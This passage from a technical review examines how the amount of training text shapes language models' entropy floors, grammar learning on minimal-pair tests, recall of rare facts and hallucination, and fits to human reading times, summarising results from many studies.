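They suggest that both theories may be right at different stages. Early in training, a model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and the statistics of the text set the rate. Later the predictions sharpen and the rate follows the one-third rule. The two sides also measured different things, since Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of unique text and let each model make many passes over it, while the one-third rule describes progress during a run.

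However, the small-scale evidence does not fit a universal exponent. When Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the same number of sample sizes on each corpus, the ranges they measured for the exponent on TinyStories and WikiText did not overlap. At that scale, the kind of text changed the rate of improvement. Nobody has run the same test at trillions of tokens, so it is unknown whether the difference persists.

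### The entropy of English

The statistics of language also set the floor. This irreducible loss is the entropy of the text given unlimited context, which is the average surprise of a perfect predictor. Claude Shannon tried to measure it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by asking people to guess a text one character at a time. From their guesses, he estimated an entropy of about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for a reader who knew the preceding 100 characters. He thought the entropy levelled off at about that length of context, so earlier text would add little.

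Hilberg reinterpreted the same data in 1990 and argued that the entropy per character was still falling, in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters. If that continued indefinitely, the floor would be zero. A text four times as long would contain only twice as much information, and a reader with enough context could predict the next character almost perfectly. Cagnetta and colleagues use a looser version of Hilberg's hypothesis, which allows a floor above zero. Their values of γ, around 0.3, imply a slower decline than Hilberg's exponent of 0.5.

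Scheibner and colleagues repeated Shannon's game with language models in place of people. They gave four models up to about 10,000 characters of real text and measured their loss in predicting what came next. On web text, the loss was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and kept falling slowly up to 10,000, with no sign of levelling off. The decline was much slower than the data for short contexts would suggest. The floor for web text is therefore below half a bit per character and may be zero. Poetry was harder to predict, and its loss did seem to level off.

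Part of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that could be predicted almost with certainty given enough context. Scheibner and colleagues also tracked one model during training. Its predictions from short contexts quickly approached their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. The theory of usable context predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single training run rather than from separate models trained on different amounts of text.

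A curve that is still falling at 10,000 characters could have a floor well above zero, and two related explanations of the slow decline allow for this. Scheibner and colleagues note that a long passage also reveals general features of a text, such as its subject, and that each further page makes these clearer. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline to remaining uncertainty about the grammar that generated the text. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the observed pattern may be a lasting law or just an effect of limited text length.

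### Why the fitted floor is uncertain

The E in a scaling law is an estimate of this floor, extrapolated from a curve fitted to much smaller runs. Small changes to the fitted formula can change the estimate substantially, as Videau and colleagues' extra parameter did. Barkeshli and colleagues object more fundamentally that language has no true generating formula, so its entropy has no exact definition. A fitted E describes a particular corpus, predicted under particular conditions.

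Context length is one of those conditions, because the loss of a model that sees only 50 tokens levels off at H(50), which is higher than H(∞). Barkeshli and colleagues' lowest fitted floor for educational web text with 50-token contexts was 3.18 nats per token. Another set of runs, with 100-token contexts, gave 2.80. The training settings and fitting methods also differed, so context may not account for the whole gap. Both values are far above the 1.82 nats fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which used larger models and different text.

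The floor also depends on the type of text, and program code has its own. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) tried to predict how the floor would shift between general web text and clinical text. Vocabulary size gave the worst prediction, while a measure based on three-token sequences came closer, because clinical text follows templates that vocabulary size does not capture.

The number also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens contain more characters to predict, so the same text has a higher loss per token. Researchers can avoid this by measuring loss per byte, which for English is nearly the same as loss per character. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, or about 0.46 bits, for web pages collected in August 2026. That is about 1.5 nats per token if the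 average token has 4.8 characters, but under 1.3 if it has 4. A value such as 1.69 nats per token is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tokenizer.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results, and give a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. How much a strong model could still improve depends heavily on where in that range the floor lies. The largest models they tested from the open Delphi family, with 9.7 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Their excess loss is 0.11 nats per byte if the floor is at the top of the range and 0.19 if it is at the bottom, about two thirds more.

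## Grammar: learned early, with stubborn exceptions

Researchers mostly use minimal pairs to test how well a model handles individual grammar rules. Models learn some rules from a few million words, but models trained on trillions of tokens still get others wrong.

### How a minimal-pair test works

One minimal pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model gets the item right if the log probabilities it gives to the tokens add up to a higher total for the grammatical sentence. Random guessing would score 50% on average. A score far below 50% means the model regularly favours the ungrammatical sentence, so it has learned a pattern that conflicts with the rule.

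This pair comes from *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, called paradigms, which cover 12 areas of English grammar. A program generated the sentences by filling templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000. Twenty people judged a sample from each paradigm. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual verdicts did so 88.6% of the time. Researchers usually compare models with the individual figure.

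An n-gram model built from 3.1 billion tokens scored 61%, while an LSTM trained on 83 million tokens scored 70%. GPT-2, trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, reached 82%. Four sizes of GPT-2 scored within about a point of each other, so Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the amount of data mattered more than the number of parameters.

### The 2019 forecast

In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) argued that larger corpora would not fix the remaining errors. They trained 125 LSTMs on Wikipedia text, one for each combination of five corpus sizes (2, 10, 20, 40 and 80 million words), five network widths and five samples of text. The tests covered agreement between a verb and its subject, and between a reflexive pronoun such as "himself" and the noun it refers to. All the verbs were common, such as "is" and "has", so even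 the smallest corpus contained both their singular and plural forms.

| Construction | Example | Effect of more text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb next to its subject | the author has/\*have books | 95.6% at 2 million words, over 99% from 10 million |
| Phrase in between | the author next to the guards has/\*have books | Consistent improvement |
| Long coordination | the authors know many different languages and have/\*has books | Improvement from 10 to 80 million |
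| Short coordination | the authors laugh and have/\*has books | No improvement from 10 to 80 million |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | the manager that the architects like doubted himself/\*themselves | 61% to 76%, whatever the corpus or network size |

(An asterisk marks the ungrammatical form.)

The coordination results are odd because the short sentences look easier. The models seem to have learned patterns tied to particular sentence structures, since a model that had learned the rule would apply it however long the first verb phrase is.

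Widening the LSTMs helped only up to 400 units per layer. Two early transformers, GPT and BERT, were trained on 1 billion and 3.3 billion words, yet they did no better than the LSTMs on seven of the ten kinds of subject–verb agreement. This comparison is only approximate, because the transformers' scores came from another study that used rarer verbs and a different scoring method.

To estimate how much text would be enough, van Schijndel and colleagues assumed that every doubling of the corpus removes the same share of the errors. If that share is r, then after k doublings:

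error = current error × (1 − r)^k

They took r from the step from 20 to 40 million words, which had brought the largest improvement after the first increase. With that value, every construction still below human accuracy would need over 10 billion tokens to reach it, and most would need trillions to reach 99.99% accuracy.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to r. Suppose a model makes errors on 30% of items and the target is 10%. If each doubling removes 10% of the errors, the model needs about 1,400 times as much text; if each removes 5%, it needs 2.8 million times as much. Van Schijndel and colleagues' alternative estimates vary even more. For long coordination, extrapolating from the step between 10 and 20 million words gives 4 × 10⁷⁸ tokens, from 20 to 40 million gives 10¹⁰, and from 40 to 80 million gives 2 × 10¹⁶. These figures show that accuracy was improving slowly and erratically,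 but they are useless as estimates of the corpus size needed.

Warstadt and colleagues made a similar forecast from LSTMs and an early transformer trained on up to 83 million tokens. They assumed that each doubling of the training data adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. The LSTM gained only about 0.36 points per doubling on islands, which are phrases that English does not allow a question word to move out of. They estimated that human-like performance on the hardest areas would take well over 10²⁰ tokens.

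### What happened with more text

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) soon provided a test of these forecasts in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* They studied RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. They compared twelve models, three at each of four corpus sizes from 1 million to 1 billion words, with the original RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion. The table gives BLiMP accuracy, averaged over the three models at each of the four smaller sizes.

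| Area of grammar | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | One person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "That chair", not "that chairs" | 61% | 91% | 94% | 96% | 97% | 92% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 53% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context | 55% | 72% | 78% | 81% | 81% | 88% |
| Islands | 49% | 51% | 62% | 67% | 81% | 85% |
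| Quantifiers such as "at most" | 66% | 61% | 62% | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| All of BLiMP | 59% | 72% | 78% | 82% | 85% | 89% |

Performance on simple agreement plateaus early because little is left to learn, as it does for the syntax of programming languages. Performance on quantifiers barely changes with the amount of text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quantifiers depend on subtle points of meaning and use.

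The island scores show why the forecasts went wrong. Between 1 and 10 million words, RoBERTa gained about 0.4 points per doubling, almost the same as the LSTM did. A straight line through its scores at those two corpus sizes would also have predicted an impossibly large corpus. But accuracy then rose by 30 points, to about four points below the score for one person at 30 billion words. The estimate of 10²⁰ tokens is over a billion times larger than that corpus.

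An LSTM might not have improved in the same way. RoBERTa has a different design and uses the words after the gap it is filling, and its largest corpus also added news and web pages. The forecast by van Schijndel and colleagues held up better. RoBERTa passed the human score on subject–verb agreement somewhere between 1 and 30 billion words, a range that includes their minimum of 10 billion. But BLiMP's average for agreement mixes easy constructions with hard ones, so it does not show how RoBERTa did on short coordination.

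Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal representations. About 10 million words produced 90% of the improvement on syntax. Results on meaning, such as who did what to whom, were still improving slightly after 100 million. On a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy rose substantially only between 1 and 30 billion words. Scores on most of the broader language-understanding tasks were also still improving at 30 billion. Most of the extra text therefore seems to improve abilities other than basic grammar.

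However, a model can represent a sentence's structure without using it to predict words. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) tested the same twelve smaller models for both abilities. They could recover 56% of the links in sentences' grammatical trees from the representations of models trained on 1 million words, 61% at 10 million, 69% at 100 million and 74% at 1 billion. Prediction improved less regularly. The models trained on a billion words did best on only three of six groups of constructions, and they were clearly worse than those trained on 10 or 100 million words at predicting a second clause after an opening such as "Because the students did not like the material".

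Chance differences between training runs were also large. One model trained on 100 million words beat all three billion-word models on average, and another trained on the same amount scored 15 points lower. Comparing just two models could therefore suggest almost any effect of data on grammar.

### How far 100 million words can go

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests how much a model can learn from 100 million words or fewer, roughly a childhood's worth of language. Under the 2026 rules, set out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), leaderboard models may make about ten passes over that text. A smaller category has a limit of 10 million words.

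*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) reports that some entries performed about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May. In a separate evaluation, Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.16%. More than 100,000 times as much text therefore raised the score by about three and a half points, though differences in design and scoring make the comparison rough.

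Models trained on small corpora do relatively well on grammar tests. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports that a 360-million-parameter model trained on 10 million words scored almost 70% on BLiMP, a grammar test, but only 50.4% on a test of world knowledge where guessing gets 50%.

Better methods account for some of the success of small models. Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the training objective or the model's design worked best. Many teams instead presented text in order of difficulty, with less success. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) are more cautious about comparing models with children. They point out that ten passes over 100 million words add up to a billion words of reading, whereas a child hears each sentence once. They also find that models trained on child-sized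 corpora generally remain below human level on syntax, and that making the text more like speech to children has mixed effects.

### Thirty sentences against 15 trillion tokens

A model can have a high average on BLiMP and still fail completely on some paradigms. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) found nine paradigms on which a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters scored below 50% after 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text. Training the same design on 10 billion tokens raised the overall score from 75% to 80%, but scores on some of the weak paradigms hardly changed.

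One of them tests sentences such as "It's himself that the boy admires" against "It's himself that admires the boy". Accuracy was 37.2% with 100 million tokens and 36.2% with 10 billion. During the longer run, it rose at first and then declined. Llama-3 70B scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. This may be because ordinary text contains many sentences like "It was the king himself who ordered it", where a verb follows "himself who". More web text would then strengthen the wrong expectation.

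Renduchintala and Bhatia suspected that the corpus contained too few useful examples. To test this, they had a larger language model write short documents in many genres, from legal texts to children's stories, each including a sentence that fitted the template of one weak paradigm. They replaced 1% of the training corpus with these documents, which contained about 3,000 target sentences, and trained a new model from scratch with the same settings. They did this separately for each of the nine paradigms and also tried smaller amounts. In the control model's corpus, the 1% was synthetic text that did not target any paradigm.

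The table shows the four paradigms that also have results from larger corpora. The last two columns are for the small model trained on 100 million tokens, including the targeted text.

| Paradigm | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens | Llama-3 70B | About 30 targeted sentences | About 3,000 targeted sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It's himself that…" | 37.2% | 36.2% | 49.6% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
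| "Ever" in a sentence with "only" | 20.9% | 57.8% | 63.8% | 41.9% | 69.4% |
| "There" with "every", "all" or "most" | 23.4% | 23.2% | 57.6% | 13.2% | 51.8% |
| Question about part of a clause used as a subject | 40.4% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 40.5% | 52.2% |

Training on about 30 sentences, shown 20 times each, improved performance on the "himself" paradigm more than 15 trillion tokens of general text did for a model over 500 times larger. With 3,000 sentences, scores on eight of the nine paradigms rose by 12 to 49 points. The control model showed no such pattern, so synthetic text in general does not explain the gains.

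The size of the smaller gains is less certain, because scores varied considerably between models for no obvious reason. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested all eleven models (the original, the control and the nine targeted ones) on every paradigm. On questions about part of a subject clause, the targeted model scored 52.2%, only slightly above the 49.5% of a model whose extra data targeted something else. On another paradigm, also about "only" and "ever", accuracy rose from 55% to over 90% in five models that had received examples of unrelated constructions. Still, the targeted model scored highest of all eleven on each of the eight improved paradigms, which would be very unlikely by chance. The gains for "himself", for "ever" with "only", and for "there" with "every" are also far larger than the variation between the other models.

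### A rule or a template?

The added sentences followed the same templates as the test. A model can therefore get the "himself" pairs right by learning that a noun phrase, rather than a verb, follows "It's himself that", without learning the general rule for what a reflexive can refer to.

The model probably didn't just memorise sentences, since the genres and vocabulary varied, but the results on related paradigms suggest that it learned something narrow. The model trained with extra "himself" sentences scored 49.9% on another reflexive paradigm, compared with 49.0% for the original model, and its scores on the remaining reflexive paradigms stayed within a few points of the original's. Another model was trained with sentences in which a relative clause separates "what" from the verb it belongs to, as in "Ann knows what the boy who left bought". Its accuracy on these sentences rose from 24%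 to 41%, but stayed at 52% on the version without the relative clause.

The use of templates in these tests also raises doubts about the original failures. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's sentences for having little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues' answer is that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so grammar still explains the difference. This is less convincing when the grammatical sentence has an unusual form. The template for "there" with "every", for example, produces supposedly correct sentences such as "Every guest was there leaving". A model that assigns this sentence a low probability may be reflecting English usage, so low scores on such items are weak evidence that a model lacks a rule people use.

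The experiment therefore shows that a small transformer can learn particular constructions from very few examples, and that general web text is an inefficient source of them, but it does not show that targeted data teaches broad grammatical rules.

### Missing data or a limited architecture?

The one paradigm that did not improve, principle_A_c_command, contains sentences such as "The girls who know Tom admire themselves", each paired with an ungrammatical version, here one ending in "himself". The model has to connect the pronoun to "girls" rather than to the nearer noun, "Tom". Accuracy was 49.0% without targeted sentences, 46.1% with about 30 and 46.0% with about 3,000. Van Schijndel and colleagues' LSTMs had trouble with the same kind of sentence in 2019.

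Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the distance and the distracting noun make this construction hard, and that learning it may take many more examples. They did not raise the share of added examples above 1% of the corpus or try another model design. The next step is to raise that share to 5% or 10%. If accuracy then rises, including on sentences built differently from the added ones, the original corpus had too few examples for this model. If it stays near 50%, researchers should keep the corpus fixed and change the model's size or design. If a different model learned the rule from the same text, that would show that the first model's size or design had prevented it from learning the rule.

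Llama-3's failures cannot settle the question, because nobody has counted how often these constructions occur in its training text. Even a precise count would not be enough, because a model can learn a rare construction from more common, related ones, and some sentences lead a model to favour rules based on hierarchical structure over rules based on word order. Training a model on a corpus without the target construction, and then on one without the related constructions either, would show which sentences it learns from.

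Each version of these experiments needs several training runs because scores vary so much by chance. The tests should also include made-up words, which Warstadt and colleagues recommend to check whether a model has learned an abstract rule. Even then, both explanations can be true. If one design needs 100,000 examples of a construction and another needs 30, either more data or a better architecture would fix the first model's errors.

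## Rare facts and rare words: the long tail

The grammar rules that models learn early come up in almost every sentence, while most names, dates and technical terms come up in very few. These rare items make up the long tail of a corpus. Some may occur only once, or never, in any corpus a developer can collect.

### Zipf's law and a toy model

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a corpus is roughly proportional to r^(−s), where r is the word's rank from most to least common and s is close to 1. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. The frequencies of facts follow a similar pattern, though s can differ.

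A toy model shows what this implies for learning. Suppose that s is 1.5 for facts, that a corpus contains D mentions of facts, and that a model learns a fact after seeing it k times. The constant C makes the frequencies add up to 1.

expected sightings of fact r = D × C × r^(−1.5)

The model learns every fact with at least k expected sightings, which means every fact up to rank r*:

r* = (CD/k)^(2/3)

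The share of mentions that concern facts it has not learned is the sum of the remaining frequencies:

missed share ≈ 2C × r*^(−1/2) ∝ (k/D)^(1/3)

The data exponent is therefore 1/3, so halving the missed share takes eight times as much text. The table shows the results for k = 10.

| Mentions in the corpus | Facts learned | Share of mentions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1,100 | 2.3% |
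| 8 million | 4,500 | 1.1% |
| 64 million | 18,200 | 0.6% |

With each eightfold increase in training text, the model learns four times as many facts, but the new facts are so rare that the missed share only halves. The number of sightings needed to learn a fact changes the multiplier but not the exponent. A model that needed one sighting instead of eight would halve its missed share on the same text.

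The average falls smoothly, but each fact is learned abruptly. With k = 10, the fact at rank 10,000 stays unknown until the corpus contains about 26 million mentions. Scores on a test of similarly rare facts would stay flat until the corpus approached that size, then rise sharply.

Hutter derived the general result in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). In his model, the learner stores every item it sees and makes errors only on items it has never seen, so k is 1. With frequencies proportional to r^(−s), the error falls as D^(−(s−1)/s), which is again D^(−1/3) for s = 1.5. At any corpus size, most of the error comes from items with a frequency of about 1/D, which would appear about once in a corpus of that size. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error would fall exponentially instead.

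Michaud and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to skills in their quantization model. As *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains, they divide what a model can learn into discrete units, or "quanta", which the model learns in order, starting with those most frequent in the corpus. A smooth loss curve could then be the sum of many small, sudden improvements.

The predicted rate depends heavily on s. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated s at 1.23 in *Predictable Confabulations*, using the frequencies of 65,026 concepts in a database of scholarly works. They note that Michaud and colleagues had found about 1.24 for the quanta in one Pythia model. With s = 1.23, halving the missed share takes about 41 times as much text. The uncertainty range for s runs from 1.18, which would require about 94 times as much, to 1.30, which would require about 20 times.

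The figure of 41 is almost the same as the 42 that the theory of usable context gives for TinyStories, but the two theories are otherwise unrelated, so a matching exponent is weak evidence for either. Power laws can also arise without Zipf's law, as the random-walk experiments showed. The toy model's most useful prediction is the more specific one that accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact occurs.

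### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested that prediction on real corpora. For each item in two sets of factual questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned Dante and Florence.

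Accuracy rose steadily with this count in every model family they tested. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The counts overstate how often the corpus gave the answer. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only a third of the "relevant" documents contained enough information to answer the question, so 10 documents might state the fact only about three times.

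The number of relevant documents in the training corpus likely affects accuracy itself. Questions with few relevant documents do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full web corpus and once after deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those that had had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

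They doubted that more web text would help much. If the pattern for BLOOM held, a corpus five times as large would add only about seven points. Text from other sources might not fill the gaps either, because the same facts were rare in all five separately collected corpora. Document counts per question had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora.

Accuracy on rare facts rose with model size, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a straight line to BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size, using questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵. Both estimates extend the line to models thousands of times larger than the largest one tested.

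Retrieval worked much better. The researchers used a keyword search to find three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question and added them to the model's input. Accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts. The model no longer had to have memorised the answer, though the search was slightly less reliable for obscure subjects.

### How many facts fit in a model

More text cannot add facts to a model that has no capacity left to store them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies. They chose every birth date, employer and university at random, so a model could not infer these details and had to store them. A birth date with 67,200 possible values contains about 16 bits of information.

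Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. A birth date therefore takes up about 8 parameters after 1,000 appearances and 16 after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

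In the toy model, more text steadily reduces the missed share until storage is full, after which adding text has no effect. Halving the missed share requires storing four times as many facts, which takes about four times as many parameters and eight times as much text.

The quality of the surrounding text can matter more than the limit. When seven eighths of the training tokens were random "junk" biographies, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a large amount of poor text could therefore leave a model knowing fewer rare facts. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Web addresses might do the same in a real corpus by letting a model learn which sites are worth memorising.

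These experiments used only lists of facts, but a real model also has to store other things, such as grammar and reasoning. The experiments also give no storage rate for facts seen only a few times. Smith and colleagues use superposition to suggest how model size and fact frequency might combine in that range. In their account, a model recalls a fact only if its signal is stronger than the interference from overlapping facts. Seeing the fact more often strengthens the signal, and adding parameters weakens the interference. In terms of the toy model, a larger model has a smaller k.

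### What current models know

Smith and colleagues tested this idea by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checking whether the references were real. Their main analysis covered 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Model size and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten times as many parameters raised the accuracy score by about 0.22 in most model families, and ten times as many works on the topic raised it by about 0.08. The number of published works is a rough guide to how much a corpus contains about a topic, so the 0.08 figure could understate the effect of data.

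Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar effect of size with 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, the size needed for a given score had been halving about every three and a half months.

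Training corpora generally grew over those years, so this suggests that the number of parameters, rather than the amount of text, limited open models' knowledge of obscure facts. But the test's design makes the effect of size look somewhat more consistent than it is, because Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

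A model may also give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the article text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that asked for the fact in reverse, which are harder for models.

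GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning before answering | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

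Rare facts were thus mostly stored but hard to recall. More text would do little for a stored fact unless it made the fact easier to recall. Letting the model reason before answering recovered many of these facts. Smaller models, however, had often not stored the facts at all. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 23% in the largest, with 27 billion.

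These results make Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation look far too pessimistic. Gemini 3 Pro could directly answer all four questions for about 60% of the facts from the least viewed pages, and Li estimates that the leading closed models store about as much as an open model with a few trillion parameters, which is far fewer than 10¹⁸. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and page views are not document counts. Rare facts on Wikipedia are also among the easier ones to learn, since nearly every developer trains on it. On Li's most obscure questions, the best models scored only 22–28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

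Knowledge of specialist facts has also improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models without search on 6,000 difficult questions in subjects such as law, health and software. The best accuracy in November 2025 was 39%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 68% on Artificial Analysis' October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. As with any comparison between released models, larger corpora may not be the cause.

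### A reported ceiling on knowledge

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, concluded instead that knowledge stops improving with scale. He tested two families of open models, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion). Accuracy on 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark stayed between 19% and 20% at every size, while loss fell by 31%. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from about 2% to 31%.

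This is poor evidence of a ceiling on knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so a flat line at that level shows only that the models were too weak for the test. College mathematics and abstract algebra also require reasoning, not just recall of facts. Marín compared models of different sizes, not models trained on different amounts of text, so the flat line is not evidence about larger corpora.

The paper's numbers also conflict. In a second experiment, two of the same OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before any changes, and Marín does not explain why these scores differ from those in the first experiment. All the MMLU scores in the second experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests it may have used as few as 16 questions.

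Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and warns that the results may not apply to other designs. Results from newer models are clear evidence against a general ceiling. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis has dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, from its main index. Kandpal and colleagues had found that even among models of OPT's generation, larger ones answered more factual questions correctly.

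### Facts seen once, and errors that more data cannot remove

Some facts will be missing from any corpus, however large. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to set a lower limit on a pretrained model's error rate. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument rests on the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical rule that uses the facts seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further mentions would then concern people whose birthdays the corpus has not covered. A model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but the rest of the text does not reveal the missing ones, so a model that always names a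 date will almost always be wrong about those people.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing a true statement with recognising one. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability, then test it on a mixture of half true and half false statements. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (true statements / false statements) − δ

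where δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. For birthdays that the model has never seen, the classifier can only guess, so its misclassification rate is about 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes the second term tiny. If δ is also small, as Kalai and colleagues expect after pretraining, the error rate on those birthdays must be close to 100%.

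Hutter's model predicts how this limit changes as a corpus grows. In the model, the expected share of mentions whose fact appears only once in the corpus almost exactly equals the error. If s is 1.5, eight times as much text halves both, but neither reaches zero.

How far the proof applies to very large corpora depends on its assumptions. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced the limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of their result is uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, while another avoids this by adding an assumption about probabilities.

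A model can also avoid the limit by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give no more credit for admitting ignorance than for a wrong answer. In Jackson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly but gave a wrong answer to only 26% of the rest. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured Gemini 4 Argon giving wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Post-training can therefore prevent most false answers about rare facts without teaching the model those facts.

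### Better predictions that look less human

Learning the long tail can make a model worse at predicting how people read. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict, so psychologists estimate reading times from the probability a model assigns to each word. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, examined how these estimates change during training.

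They used snapshots of eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They compared each snapshot's surprise values with the reading times of 181 people reading stories and the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. They measured how much each snapshot's values improved a statistical model of reading times that already accounted for factors such as word length.

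For most of the models, the match was best after about 2 billion training tokens and then worsened until training ended at about 300 billion. Model size made no consistent difference at the best point, but by the end, the larger the model, the worse the match. Oh and Schuler trained much smaller models of their own, which did not show the same decline, apparently because they could not learn to predict text as accurately.

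Oh and Schuler suggest that the models became better than people at predicting nouns and adjectives, the kinds of word where huge amounts of text help most. A reader slows down at an unfamiliar name that a large model predicts easily. Most rare words are nouns or adjectives, so this fits the idea that the long tail is responsible for the mismatch, but Oh and Schuler did not test the effect of word frequency. They acknowledge that including it in their statistical model might change the amount of training data at which the language models best predict reading times.

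These results come from snapshots taken during training, so a model trained to completion on 2 billion tokens might not match readers equally well. More training did not make the models worse at predicting text. It hurts here only because the goal is to imitate human readers, and a researcher with that goal can use an earlier snapshot.

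## Code: syntax saturates while names keep improving

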